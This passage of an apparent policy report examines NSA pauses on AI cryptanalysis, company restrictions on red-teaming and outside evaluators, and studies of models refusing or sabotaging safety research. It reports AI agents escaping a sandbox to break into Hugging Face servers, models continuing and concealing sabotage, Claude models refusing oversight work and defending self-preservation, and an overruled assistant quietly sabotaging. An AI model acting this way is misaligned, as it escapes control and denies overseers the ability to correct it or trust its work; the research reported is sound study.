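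The third proposal would give the NSA a first look at any significant findings in AI-backed code-breaking. The companies have already given the government early notice of some discoveries, so the main change may be that notice would become mandatory. It is unclear from the reports whether "first" means only before publication, or also before a company could warn the people who use the affected cipher. Notice before publication would be a modest requirement, but notice before users could be warned would let an intelligence agency know about a weakness in American systems while their owners did not.

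### What a pause could achieve

The simplest argument for a pause is that an undiscovered attack cannot be stolen. VandeHei reported that intelligence officials feared China might steal the companies' work, and he noted that the companies are responsible for their own security. Replacing a cipher takes years because engineers must change software, hardware and communication protocols. An attack that leaked during that time could expose everyone who had not yet switched.

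Secrecy also matters for messages that people have already sent. The NSA warned that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to read it when they can. Moving to a new cipher protects future messages but not the copies that a foreign government already holds. Delaying the discovery of attacks would keep those copies unreadable for longer, and some of their contents would lose their value in the meantime.

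Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave a different reason on a podcast broadcast on 6 December. Designers of a new cipher have to look for attacks on it, and those attacks may also work on older ciphers still in use. Somebody therefore has to decide the order in which researchers develop attacks, verify replacements and share results. Altman thought the government had "correctly" decided to make these decisions itself. His argument supports coordination, and he did not claim that research should stop. OpenAI has an interest in good relations with the government, but the problem he described is real, because two companies that each chose when to publish could easily undermine each other's precautions.

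Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, also supports letting the government decide, because he thinks it is best equipped to do so. In *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused* (2026), he estimates that halting this work at the three leading companies gains between a few months and a year or two. He thinks the halt could be justified if a break would do enough harm, but he doubts that it protects much against theft. A thief could steal a model and use it to search for attacks on ciphers. The companies are still improving their models, and they put far more effort into them than into such attacks.

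Anthropic's figures from July support him on this point. If an attack costs about $100,000 to find with the right model, a foreign intelligence service that stole the model could easily afford to repeat the search. The pause would still keep the thief from getting finished results immediately, and attacks on the most important ciphers may cost much more than the one on HAWK. But securing the models well would be more valuable than pausing one of their uses.

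### What a pause could cost

A pause at American companies does not slow an independent foreign laboratory. If American researchers are ahead, they can normally expect to find a flaw first and use their lead to warn people, but they lose that chance if they stop looking. Nic Carter, a cryptocurrency investor quoted by Mowshowitz, argued that Chinese developers would then make the discoveries and would be unlikely to report them responsibly. Carter's investments could suffer from either a sudden break or an announcement, so it is not obvious which policy would be better for him financially.

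The longer Anthropic's pause lasts, the less warning Americans would have before openly available Chinese models catch up. Carter put those models' lag at six to nine months, Mowshowitz guessed closer to 12, and one of Reuters' sources mentioned estimates of only 90 days. By early December the pause had lasted nearly two months, which was about two-thirds of the lead by the shortest estimate and about a sixth by Mowshowitz's. These are rough estimates of general ability, and a laboratory that concentrated on code-breaking might catch up sooner.

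The repair timetable makes the problem worse. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027. President Trump's June executive order gave federal agencies until 2030 to protect key exchange in their most important systems, until 2031 for digital signatures, and until 2035 to finish. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the NSA's warning also came shortly before a 1 January deadline in the agency's own rules for national security systems. Even by the longest estimate, the American lead would end before the 2030 deadline. A pause could allow time for the first and most urgent repairs, but it probably could not last until everyone had made theirs.

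Goldwasser accepts careful disclosure but not slower discovery. She wants AI companies, security agencies and academic cryptographers to coordinate more closely, and she advises engineers to choose keys large enough to withstand improvements in AI code-breaking. A pause would deprive those engineers of the best evidence of how large the improvements are. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, a member of the Cryptography Incident Review Group, similarly called for "considerable resources" to attack the assumptions behind current ciphers and to look for stronger foundations.

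Daniel Castro, who works at a technology policy think tank, applies the argument to law in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* (2026). He warns that limits on finding vulnerabilities could leave consumers, businesses and the government more exposed. He presents the NSA's proposals as part of a long history of official attempts to weaken or get round encryption, including the Clipper chip. The comparison is imperfect, because Clipper gave the government access to people's messages, whereas a pause adds no weakness. But the history matters to whether companies should trust the agency with what they find.

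Christopher Soghoian, a cybersecurity expert, told Reuters that the effort was doomed because "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math". Mowshowitz replied that governments have restricted some mathematics for decades and can largely do so in practice. The government can probably keep three American companies from doing this research, at least for a while, but it can't do the same to a laboratory in China. Soghoian is therefore right if the aim is to keep the flaws unknown, though the restriction might still gain a few months for repairs.

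Mowshowitz himself described another danger, that many undiscovered attacks could come within reach if models keep improving while nobody tests them on ciphers. A company or criminal that resumed the search might then find many of them in a short time. Regular testing would reveal them a few at a time, which would be easier for defenders to handle. *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026) reports that "industry heavyweights and independent experts" believe the proposed controls would harm national security.

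A short delay on particular findings is therefore easier to justify than a general halt. The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found in 2026 could already be stolen, so restricting access to them makes sense while engineers replace the affected ciphers. Stopping the search for more would leave Americans unaware of weaknesses that others may be about to discover.

### An agency that both breaks and secures codes

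VandeHei called the NSA the only federal agency able to test the leading models and handle an unexpected encryption crisis. But a new attack on a common cipher could divide the agency's codebreakers and codemakers, as DES apparently did, because the attack might also let the agency read foreign messages that it has collected but cannot decrypt.

The agency has handled this conflict badly at times. One example is Dual_EC, a method of generating random numbers that NIST made a standard in 2006. Computers use random numbers to make keys, so an attacker who can predict them does not need to break the cipher. Dual_EC uses two fixed points, *P* and *Q*, on an elliptic curve. Points on such a curve can be added together, and *sP* means *P* added to itself *s* times. Computing *sP* from *s* is easy, but working back from *sP* to *s* is impractical. In simplified form, the generator works as follows:

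1. It starts with a secret number *s*.
2. It computes *sQ* and outputs most of that point's horizontal coordinate, leaving out 16 bits.
3. It computes *sP* and uses that point's horizontal coordinate as the next secret number.

If whoever chose the points knows a number *e* for which *P* = *eQ*, they can take one output, try all 65,536 values of the missing bits, and recover *sQ*. Multiplying *sQ* by *e* gives *sP*, and therefore the generator's next secret number. They can then predict everything the generator will produce, while the numbers still look random to anyone who does not know *e*.

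The NSA supplied the points. In 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft showed from the published standard that such a back door was possible, but could not prove that anyone held the key to it. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 revealed that the NSA had worked to weaken encryption standards, and NIST withdrew Dual_EC the next year. Castro writes that the affair damaged confidence in the government's role in setting standards. Dual_EC also put users at risk from parties other than the NSA. Juniper Networks, an American company, used it in some of its firewalls with a different *Q*. In 2015 Juniper discovered that an intruder had altered the firewalls' software. Outside researchers found that the intruder had replaced Juniper's *Q* with another point, which could let whoever chose it read encrypted traffic.

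EternalBlue, a tool for breaking into computers through a flaw in Microsoft Windows, illustrates a different failure. The NSA found the flaw, which it had not created, and kept it secret. Former officials told the *Washington Post* that the agency had used the tool for more than five years. It warned Microsoft only after learning that someone had stolen the tool. Microsoft released a fix in March 2017, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool in April. In May the WannaCry attack used it to spread to more than 200,000 computers and disrupted about a third of the National Health Service's trusts in England. The NotPetya attack in June also used it, and the White House later put the damage from that attack at $10 billion.

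The victims could have avoided much of this harm by installing Microsoft's patch, which the NSA's warning, though late, had made possible. But EternalBlue weakens the argument that dangerous findings are safer with the agency than with a company, because thieves stole it from the NSA.

The agency has also acted well. In January 2020 it told Microsoft about a serious flaw in how Windows checked digital certificates, and took public credit for the report. In its December 2026 warning, it urged people to replace the ciphers that protect their messages. An agency that cared only about reading foreign messages would not have done so. According to VandeHei, the NSA issued the warning sooner than the companies expected.

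### How the government decides whether to disclose a flaw

Since 2010 the US government has had a procedure for weighing these interests, called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. "Equities" here means the interests that different agencies have in a flaw. The White House published the current rules in November 2017. They work as follows:

1. An agency that finds a new flaw which is not publicly known submits it to a secretariat, with a recommendation to disclose it or keep it secret. The NSA runs the secretariat.
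2. The secretariat tells the other agencies within one business day. Those with an interest have five business days to agree or object.
3. If they disagree, their specialists meet within seven business days to look for a consensus.
4. Otherwise the Equities Review Board decides, by majority vote if necessary. Its members come from ten departments and agencies, including Commerce, Treasury and the Central Intelligence Agency. An agency that loses can take the dispute to the National Security Council.
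5. If the board chooses disclosure, an agency informs the product's maker, within seven business days where possible. If it chooses secrecy, it reconsiders the decision every year.

This is better than leaving the choice to the NSA, because departments that represent businesses and ordinary users get a vote. But nobody from outside the government takes part. The rules also allow agreements with foreign governments or private companies to limit what the government discloses. A company that showed its finding to the NSA first, under a confidentiality agreement, might therefore keep it out of the normal process, even by accident.

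The process was also designed mainly for flaws in particular products. If a flaw is in a cryptographic function that the NSA has certified or approved, the rules make the NSA responsible for submitting it. The rules are less clear about a mathematical attack on a public cipher that thousands of makers use and nobody owns, which is closer to what Anthropic and OpenAI seem to have found.

The first official figures, published in 2025, showed that the government disclosed 39 flaws in fiscal 2023, ten of which it had first considered in earlier years. This suggests that the government sometimes changes its decisions when it reconsiders them. But the figures did not include the number of flaws it kept, so outsiders cannot calculate the share it disclosed. In 2015 the NSA said it had disclosed more than 91 per cent of the flaws that had gone through its internal review and were in products made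 or used in the United States. Even if that is accurate, a few withheld flaws can do great harm, as EternalBlue did.

### What a first look would need

An early look by the NSA could be useful because the agency may already know of an attack, or may see that a company's version is more dangerous than the company realises. But the agency could also learn about a flaw and then delay the repair. Several conditions would reduce that risk.

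The company should report each finding to a defensive body at the same time. NIST and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect civilian networks, are possible choices because neither intercepts foreign messages. Britain's confirmation of the December discovery is less useful as an independent check than it may appear, because it came from the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ, Britain's interception agency.

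Independent cryptographers should also see the evidence. Such a review is feasible, since the Cryptography Incident Review Group assessed Anthropic's lattice results before the public saw them. Knodel, who praised the group, noted that news of its existence set off rumours of a catastrophe. A permanent panel with regular work would attract less attention than one formed during a crisis. Some of its members would need to be foreign, because both the ciphers and the experts who can judge them are found in many countries.

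There should also be a deadline. Software researchers commonly give a product's maker 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it. A broken cipher can take far longer to replace, so 90 days would be too short a wait before full publication. But the NSA could have a few days to comment before the company warns the makers of affected systems. Any longer delay should need approval from someone outside the agency, with written reasons and a review date. A panel like the appeal committee of the 1980s review scheme, but with access to secret evidence, could decide whether to approve it.

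Finally, the government should close the exception for confidentiality agreements and publish how many findings it has received, disclosed and withheld. None of this would stop NSA staff from using a flaw while others were repairing it. A short deadline would limit how long they could do so, and it would be easier to enforce than a promise not to look at the flaw.

### The five questions applied

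The withheld weaknesses could hurt the public directly, because they affect cryptography that protects the internet. This gives the NSA a much better reason for restraint than it had in the 1970s, when it mostly feared good ciphers. It is not yet possible to judge how serious the danger is, because neither the companies nor the government has named the algorithms.

The NSA appears to have decided on its own to seek the pauses, and no report mentions an independent body that could overrule it. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads the administration's task force on advanced AI, but he also oversees the NSA. It is not yet known who would decide under the proposed rules or whether a company could appeal.

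Others would probably find many of the same flaws. Anthropic and OpenAI made their discoveries separately, so more than one company can find such flaws, although they have not revealed whether they found the same ones. Estimates of how soon a foreign laboratory will match them range from three months to a year.

Defensive work has sped up. Caputo and colleagues reported that eight large technology companies backed the NSA's call to replace old ciphers. It is unclear whether the pauses also stop AI companies from testing the replacements. Such testing matters a great deal because the world is about to depend on lattice standards that have had much less scrutiny than RSA.

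No report gives an end date for the pauses. *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) notes that it was also unclear whether the proposals would become formal rules. A pause could reasonably end once the most important systems have new ciphers, or sooner if there is evidence that a rival is close to the same attacks. Without such a condition, the companies can resume only when the NSA stops asking them not to, or when they are willing to accept the consequences of refusing.

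## AI companies that restrict research on their own systems

The companies that the NSA asked to stop breaking ciphers also restrict research on their own initiative. A researcher who gets past a model's safeguards can show others how to do it. A company can limit this research without government help because it owns the model, writes its customers' contracts and employs the people who know the system best. It may also be able to use copyright law, as the recording industry did in 2001.

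### The music watermarks of 2001

In September 2000 the Secure Digital Music Initiative, a group of record companies and electronics makers, invited the public to attack several schemes for controlling copies of digital music. Four of them used watermarks, faint signals hidden in a recording that a player could detect and respond to. After about three weeks, a team led by Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, said it had defeated all four. The prize was up to $10,000, but winners had to keep their methods confidential, so Felten's team gave up the money and wrote a paper.

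The team was due to present the paper at a workshop in April 2001. Shortly before, Matthew Oppenheim of the Recording Industry Association of America wrote to Felten, warning that publication would go beyond what the contest's terms allowed and could lead to action under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). The 1998 law forbids circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, or supplying tools to do so. The researchers withdrew the paper.

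The association then said it had never intended to sue. Felten's team asked a federal court to declare that they had a right to publish, and presented the paper at another conference in August. In November the judge dismissed the suit because nobody was threatening the researchers any more. As in Bernstein's case over encryption software, the restriction ended before a court made a final ruling on whether it was lawful. Oppenheim's letter had delayed the paper by nearly four months and done the industry very little harm.

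The industry was protecting its income, and the paper put no listener in danger. AI companies have a better reason to protect their safeguards. But their testing programmes often offer researchers the same choice as the contest did, between accepting payment on condition of silence and publishing at their own risk.

### The exemption that the Copyright Office refused

Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions from the DMCA's ban on circumvention, on the advice of the Register of Copyrights. One exemption already covered good-faith security research on software. It was unclear whether this protected research into problems such as racist answers from a model, which are not security flaws in the usual sense. In the round that ended in October 2024, researchers and their supporters asked for a new exemption for research on bias and other harmful behaviour in generative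 AI. The Justice Department's computer-crime section supported the idea.

The Register recommended against the exemption, and the Librarian followed her advice. She did not dispute the value of the research, but found that the researchers' difficulties came from companies suspending their accounts and enforcing terms of service, which an exemption from copyright law could not change. The refusal still stood in 2026, and the next set of exemptions is due in October 2027.

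No court has settled whether typing an unusual request into a chatbot counts as circumvention under the DMCA. If it doesn't, most testers face little legal risk under that law. Researchers who break through an access control to study a model's software face more. Even a new exemption would not have let anyone distribute circumvention tools, because the Librarian of Congress has no power to permit that.

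### What a company can do without a court

AI companies restrict research on their systems mostly through their contracts with users. At the end of 2025, OpenAI's terms of use forbade customers to "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations". Anthropic's usage policy banned jailbreaking a model to get harmful output "without prior authorization from Anthropic". Google's list of prohibited uses included "circumvention of abuse protections or safety filters", though Google said it might make exceptions for scientific or educational work. A researcher could ask Anthropic or Google for permission, but the company whose safeguards were being tested would decide.

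A company that catches someone breaking these rules rarely needs to sue, because it can close the account. Around the end of 2023, Reid Southen, a film artist, found that the image generator Midjourney would produce near-copies of stills from well-known movies. Midjourney banned him, so he had to open new accounts to continue. His results endangered nobody, though they were awkward for a company facing copyright claims.

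Companies can also hide a model's reasoning from outside researchers. Many recent models write out long reasoning before they answer, and inspectors can sometimes find a plan there that is missing from the answer. When OpenAI released its o1 model in September 2024, it showed users only a summary of this reasoning and kept the full version for its own staff. It said that it wanted to be able to monitor the full version, but it also cited competitive advantage, since rivals could train their own models on the text. It sent warnings to some users who asked the model about its reasoning, including Marco Figueroa, who ran a Mozilla programme that paid people to find flaws in AI systems.

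Selected outsiders get more access. OpenAI has let independent organisations test early versions of its models since GPT-4, and the tests of GPT-5 included deception and offensive hacking. In autumn 2026 the company judged that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity ability and said it would at first limit the strongest of these abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*. OpenAI also warned that Astra's safeguards might mistakenly interrupt legitimate work.

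Companies often require confidentiality in return for this kind of access. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 to anyone who could get past the biological safeguards on GPT-5 with a single reusable method, but it chose the participants and had them sign confidentiality agreements. Staff are bound by similar agreements. In May 2024 journalists discovered that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, or risk losing shares they had already earned. Sam Altman, its chief executive, apologised, and the company released former staff from the promise. These restrictions are in addition to the companies' limits on code-breaking help and the models' own refusals.

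### The safe-harbour proposal

In March 2024 Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor, Kevin Klyman and colleagues proposed two promises for AI companies in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. A company would promise not to sue people who tested its systems in good faith and followed its rules for reporting flaws, and not to close their accounts. More than 300 people signed an open letter in support.

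Criminals can also claim to be doing research. Under the proposal, universities or other trusted bodies could vouch for testers, or an independent reviewer could hear appeals against suspensions. Vouching would favour people with connections to those bodies. An appeal would be fairer to an unaffiliated researcher like Southen, and would give the final decision to someone outside the company.

Companies have since paid for more testing, and one of Anthropic's experiments shows why the choice of testers matters. Anthropic invited people to attack a prototype filter designed to block questions about chemical weapons and similar subjects. In more than 3,000 hours, 183 participants found no universal bypass, a single method that works for every forbidden question. In February 2025, Anthropic opened a revised version to the public for a week. Four of the 339 participants got through all eight levels,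 and one of them had found a universal bypass. The comparison is imperfect because the revised filter refused fewer harmless questions and may have been easier to beat. Still, the public test revealed a weakness that Anthropic needed to know about, and it led to a repair without causing a disaster.

The European Union came closer to the proposal in July 2025, when it published a voluntary code of practice for companies that make general-purpose AI. Meta declined to sign, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the safety chapter. Companies that sign this chapter promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators for their tests or for publishing the results. The evaluators must not misuse private data, endanger public safety or use their findings to make threats, and they must follow the company's disclosure policy, which normally may not delay publication by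 more than 30 business days. The code also asks companies to give enough outside evaluators free access to their most capable models, including the models' reasoning where it exists.

California's SB 53, also from 2025, protects some employees instead of outside testers. It bars large AI developers from punishing staff who work on the most serious risks if they report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to a responsible person inside the company. The statute does not address employees who speak to outside evaluators.

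### The dismissals at OpenAI

That gap became important in the autumn of 2026. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had escaped from their test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examine its internal records. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit that assesses the risk of people losing control of AI. The investigators' report in August showed the public how large the attack had been, though they called their investigation "brief". On 12 September, Altman promised to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to that of employees, as Anthropic had already pledged.

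On 1 October the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. The table lists the reasons each of them says the company gave, taken from Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) and NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The replies also draw on *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter by the three researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni.

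| Researcher | Work | Reason reportedly given | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomek Korbak | METR's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation | How he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job; nobody gave him details or put anything in writing |
| Mikita Balesni | The same investigation, and an agreement between companies to keep models possible to monitor | Talking too much to outside safety groups | He shared no intellectual property, removed sensitive details and kept his managers informed |
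| Jasmine Wang | Programme manager on the safety team | Opening an executive's email | She had access for recruiting, had asked the IT staff to remove it, and reported the mistake within minutes |

OpenAI says an investigation found breaches of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It told NPR that each of the three researchers had broken the rules more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In a statement quoted in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), the company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". A research leader wrote in an internal memo that the company strongly agreed with the researchers' recommendations.

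The public evidence does not settle who is right. OpenAI has not described the alleged breaches, although an employer may have good reasons not to discuss former staff. METR, which received Korbak's messages, declined to comment on the dismissals. The letter describes rules that people were still writing during the investigation, which weakens OpenAI's claim that its policies were clear. But the letter does not rule out that Korbak broke a rule without being able to tell. Wang says her dismissal concerned an email, not METR.

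Whatever the answer, the next OpenAI employee who deals with METR will know that Korbak lost his job and says it was for how he dealt with the group, so that employee has reason to say as little as possible. Korbak and colleagues asked the company to set out exactly how staff may work with outside safety groups. Written rules would protect genuine secrets better than a dismissal that nobody can interpret, and would burden OpenAI very little.

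The three sent their letter to OpenAI's own safety committees. They could sue over the dismissals, but no independent body can quickly judge whether an employee told an evaluator too much. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) argues that the episode shows the danger of leaving oversight to the companies. Koch helps AI whistleblowers for a living, so he is not neutral either.

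The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their departure as an excuse to drop METR or to narrow what evaluators could see. OpenAI kept METR, naming it on 16 November as one of four "embedded assessors" in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The fear about narrower access has more support. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many safety researchers said the programme fell far short of Altman's promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed that it did not provide employee-level access, but he praised the choice of assessors and pointed out that nobody had forced OpenAI to admit them.

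### What METR saw at Anthropic, and what the public saw

According to a Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), Anthropic expanded METR's access in October 2026. It gave six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk team, along with company hardware and desks, and gave up any veto over their published risk analysis.

An outside inspection can help even before the inspectors reach a conclusion. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its models' hacking tests and found three cases in which a model had broken into real systems. In August, while gathering records for METR, its staff found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth break-in (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). The company then searched 481 million records and found no others as serious.

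METR's review of 20 October came from an earlier and more limited arrangement. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the report. In it, Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing their own aims. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because of the limits of what the models could do and less because of the company's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there was one.

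Anthropic could have vetoed this review or cut any part of it, but did neither. The public version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), however, omitted important examples that led the reviewers to think the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version would therefore have trusted the monitoring too much. The examples may have contained details useful to an attacker, or to a model trying to avoid detection, but omitting them also made Anthropic look better.

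A second pair of documents, published on 5 November, concerned how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic gave METR far more access this time but let it publish far less of what it saw. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it aimed to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still give its overall conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had cut material, and explain which findings depended on that material.

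One known difference between the public and private reports is how they described the speed-up. The public version put it at "not yet" a factor of two, while the private version gave a central estimate of just under two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026). METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement was accurate, but it concealed how close the figure was to a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

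METR has shown that it is willing to disagree with Anthropic. In a May review, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the same kind of risk. Even so, Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has too few staff, some of them have close friends at AI companies, and METR shares a building with employees of some of those companies. Anthropic can also withdraw METR's access whenever it likes. A bank has no such power over the supervisors whom regulators place inside it, although Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared embedded evaluators to them.

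The criticism about friendships is serious, but friendships are hard to avoid in a small field, and METR discloses them. The criticism about authority matters more because METR's reviews depend on Anthropic's continued consent. This gives METR some reason to avoid provoking the company, even if it never acts on that reason.

### The companies' case

Companies argue that a published bypass helps attackers immediately because anyone with an account can copy it, and it may work for every customer until the company responds. A demonstration can also do harm by itself if the model's answer contains real instructions for a weapon. Giving full access only to vetted researchers lets defenders find and repair flaws without giving the same help to criminals.

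This justifies delaying publication, and sometimes never publishing a dangerous answer, but it does not justify a general ban on testing. A company can usually repair a safeguard much faster than the world can replace a cipher. Anthropic, for example, repaired Fable in about three weeks. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors ask for time to fix problems before publication. A fixed delay would give the company that time without letting it suppress the finding.

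Companies also have commercial reasons for secrecy. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public in 2026, and news of a broken safeguard or a weak monitoring system could lower their share price. Anthropic's redactions about research speed would hide useful methods from rivals. They might also make the world safer, if slower progress elsewhere leaves more time for precautions. An outsider cannot tell which purpose mattered more to the company.

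Amodei has answered doubts about Anthropic's motives by listing decisions that cost it money, such as its strict biological safeguards and its delay in releasing Mythos. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, accepts that the costs were substantial. These decisions are good evidence that the company takes misuse seriously. But they are weak evidence of why it restricts researchers, because turning away a critic, unlike turning away a customer, costs it almost nothing.

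Customers also have more influence than researchers. Axios reported that after customers complained about refusals, Anthropic adjusted its safeguards to interrupt 85 per cent fewer medical and biological questions. That may have been a sensible correction, but a researcher whose account the company has closed has no comparable way to make it reconsider.

A company with a stake in the findings can misjudge evidence without meaning to deceive anyone. Anthropic told Congress in a letter that its models' break-ins were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, not as a sign that the models had bad goals. It later retreated from that position, and Amodei conceded that the company could have handled the matter better. The tests were in fact misconfigured, since they were supposed to have no internet connection, but an independent investigator might have asked sooner why the models went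 ahead with the break-ins.

### The five questions applied

Some of the restricted research could help people hurt the public, especially research on bypassing safeguards to get advice on biological weapons. Other restrictions mainly protect a company's position. Southen's pictures put Midjourney's legal defence at risk, and the missing examples in Anthropic's report would have weakened its claim that it monitors its models well. The terms of service apply much the same restrictions to testers who want to expose a weak safeguard as to criminals who want to exploit it, unless the company has approved the test.

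The company nearly always decides whether to restrict research on its own systems. It can ban the tester, dismiss the employee or redact the report, and any appeal usually goes back to the company. Anthropic's agreement to let METR reveal that redactions exist is an improvement, because readers at least learn that evidence is missing. A further step would be to show the redacted passages to someone the company did not choose and could not remove, and let that person rule on the redactions.

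Others would probably find many of the bypasses even if they were kept secret, as the rapid progress of two separate teams against Fable suggests. Secrecy works much better for internal records, such as what a company's monitoring missed last month, because outsiders cannot discover this information independently, yet it is what overseers most need.

Defensive work continues, and companies have good reason to repair a bypass quickly once they know about it. They have less reason to look for problems that would delay a product. One sign of this is that Anthropic found a break-in only while preparing files for METR.

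Few of these restrictions have an end date. A ban on bypassing safeguards lasts as long as the terms that contain it, and a confidentiality agreement can outlast the model it concerns. The clearest exception is the European code's limit of 30 business days, which gives a company time to fix a flaw. A company that wants longer must show that publication would materially increase a serious risk.

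## AI models that refuse or undermine safety research

AI companies increasingly use their models as research assistants, including on research meant to make later models safer. A model could obstruct this work even if its developer never told it to. In February 2026 Anthropic listed eight ways a misaligned model, one with aims its developers did not intend, might do serious damage. The first two were holding back effort on safety research in general and sabotaging particular safety projects.

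When a model openly refuses a task, the researcher can argue with it, try another model or do the work by hand. Secret sabotage may lead the researcher to trust a false result, because the model appears to cooperate. Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how its Claude models should behave, permits refusal but forbids sabotage. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) explains that Claude may object or decline, but should not deceive the people it works for or secretly withhold effort.

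Researchers sometimes also write the first steps of a sabotage attempt and present them to a model as its own earlier work, to see whether it continues. This test gives better evidence of whether a model would continue sabotage than of whether it would start it.

### The UK institute's first study

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, shared its first results on this subject in November 2025. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 Preview, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. They told each model that it was a research assistant inside an AI company. Another AI model played the user and made up the output of the software tools. It could rewind the conversation and try a different approach if the tested model refused or suspected a test.

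The tasks involved changing or monitoring the behaviour of an AI model. Some aimed to make models less likely to protect themselves from shutdown or change, or to report people to the authorities by mistake. Others had ordinary aims, such as improving a model's mathematics. The assistant might have to write training data, summarise experiments or choose a monitoring system, and each task gave it chances to do the work badly on purpose. The researchers also varied whether the model to be changed was the assistant itself.

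A model that recognises a simulation may behave differently in real use, so the team checked how realistic its simulation was. It reran tasks from its own staff's recorded sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, in the simulation, then asked the Claude models to tell the real sessions from the simulated ones. The best model scored 62 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, and most did worse than chance. The simulated setting was therefore convincing, but the safety tasks were not, because the models could usually tell them from everyday programming by their sensitive subject matter.

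The team found no sabotage. An automated grader flagged a few sessions, but every one the researchers read was a false alarm, usually because the model had openly given a reasonable justification for a poor choice.

GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 seldom refused the safety tasks, but Opus 4.5 Preview and Sonnet 4.5 often did. They sometimes objected to the aim, writing that a model's self-preservation could be valid or that models should be free to report wrongdoing. Such objections obstruct oversight research. When asked to help train themselves, they sometimes wrote that humans should approve and supervise such work, a request that supports human control. They were also reluctant to make changes to models already in use, and sometimes offered advice instead.

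The researchers chose the safety aims partly because earlier versions of the two Claude models had reacted unusually to them, so the refusals do not show how often a model would decline typical safety work. But the models also refused requests outside the tests. Sonnet 4.5 declined to help the team format text describing the scenarios, on the grounds that the research involved deception. It also refused to help edit transcripts so that models would mistake a test for real use. Sonnet complied after a researcher wrote out why the work mattered, but Opus 4.5 Preview still refused.

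### The follow-up on four later models

In April 2026 the institute published a larger study, *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, which tested Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and a pre-release version of Opus 4.7. According to UK AISI's summary of the same title, the models worked through 297 scenarios without human help. Kirk, Souly and colleagues again found no model that began a sabotage unprompted. Refusals had almost disappeared in Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, though all four models sometimes completed only part of a task.

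The study also tested whether models would continue sabotage that researchers had begun. Mythos Preview actively continued it in 7 per cent of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4 per cent and Opus 4.6 in 3 per cent. Opus 4.7 never did. When Mythos Preview continued sabotage from a history that included reasoning about it, it hid what it was doing in 65 per cent of cases, discussing sabotage in its private reasoning while presenting the work to the user as harmless. The figure for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 was between 5 and 8 per cent.

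A model that imitates whatever comes before it might continue sabotage without any aim of its own, and the institute does not know why Mythos Preview concealed its work so often. The result still matters because companies pass unfinished work from one model to another, and a model that fails to correct a saboteur's work could spread the damage.

### Where researchers did find sabotage

Lynch and colleagues searched for bad behaviour, and by the summer of 2026 they had found a scenario that produced quiet sabotage. In it, a fictional research team wanted to remove a model's internal representations of its own introspection. The AI assistant's files showed it had already objected because it thought the change would stop the model from withdrawing consent. The project leader had overruled it and restricted what it could post.

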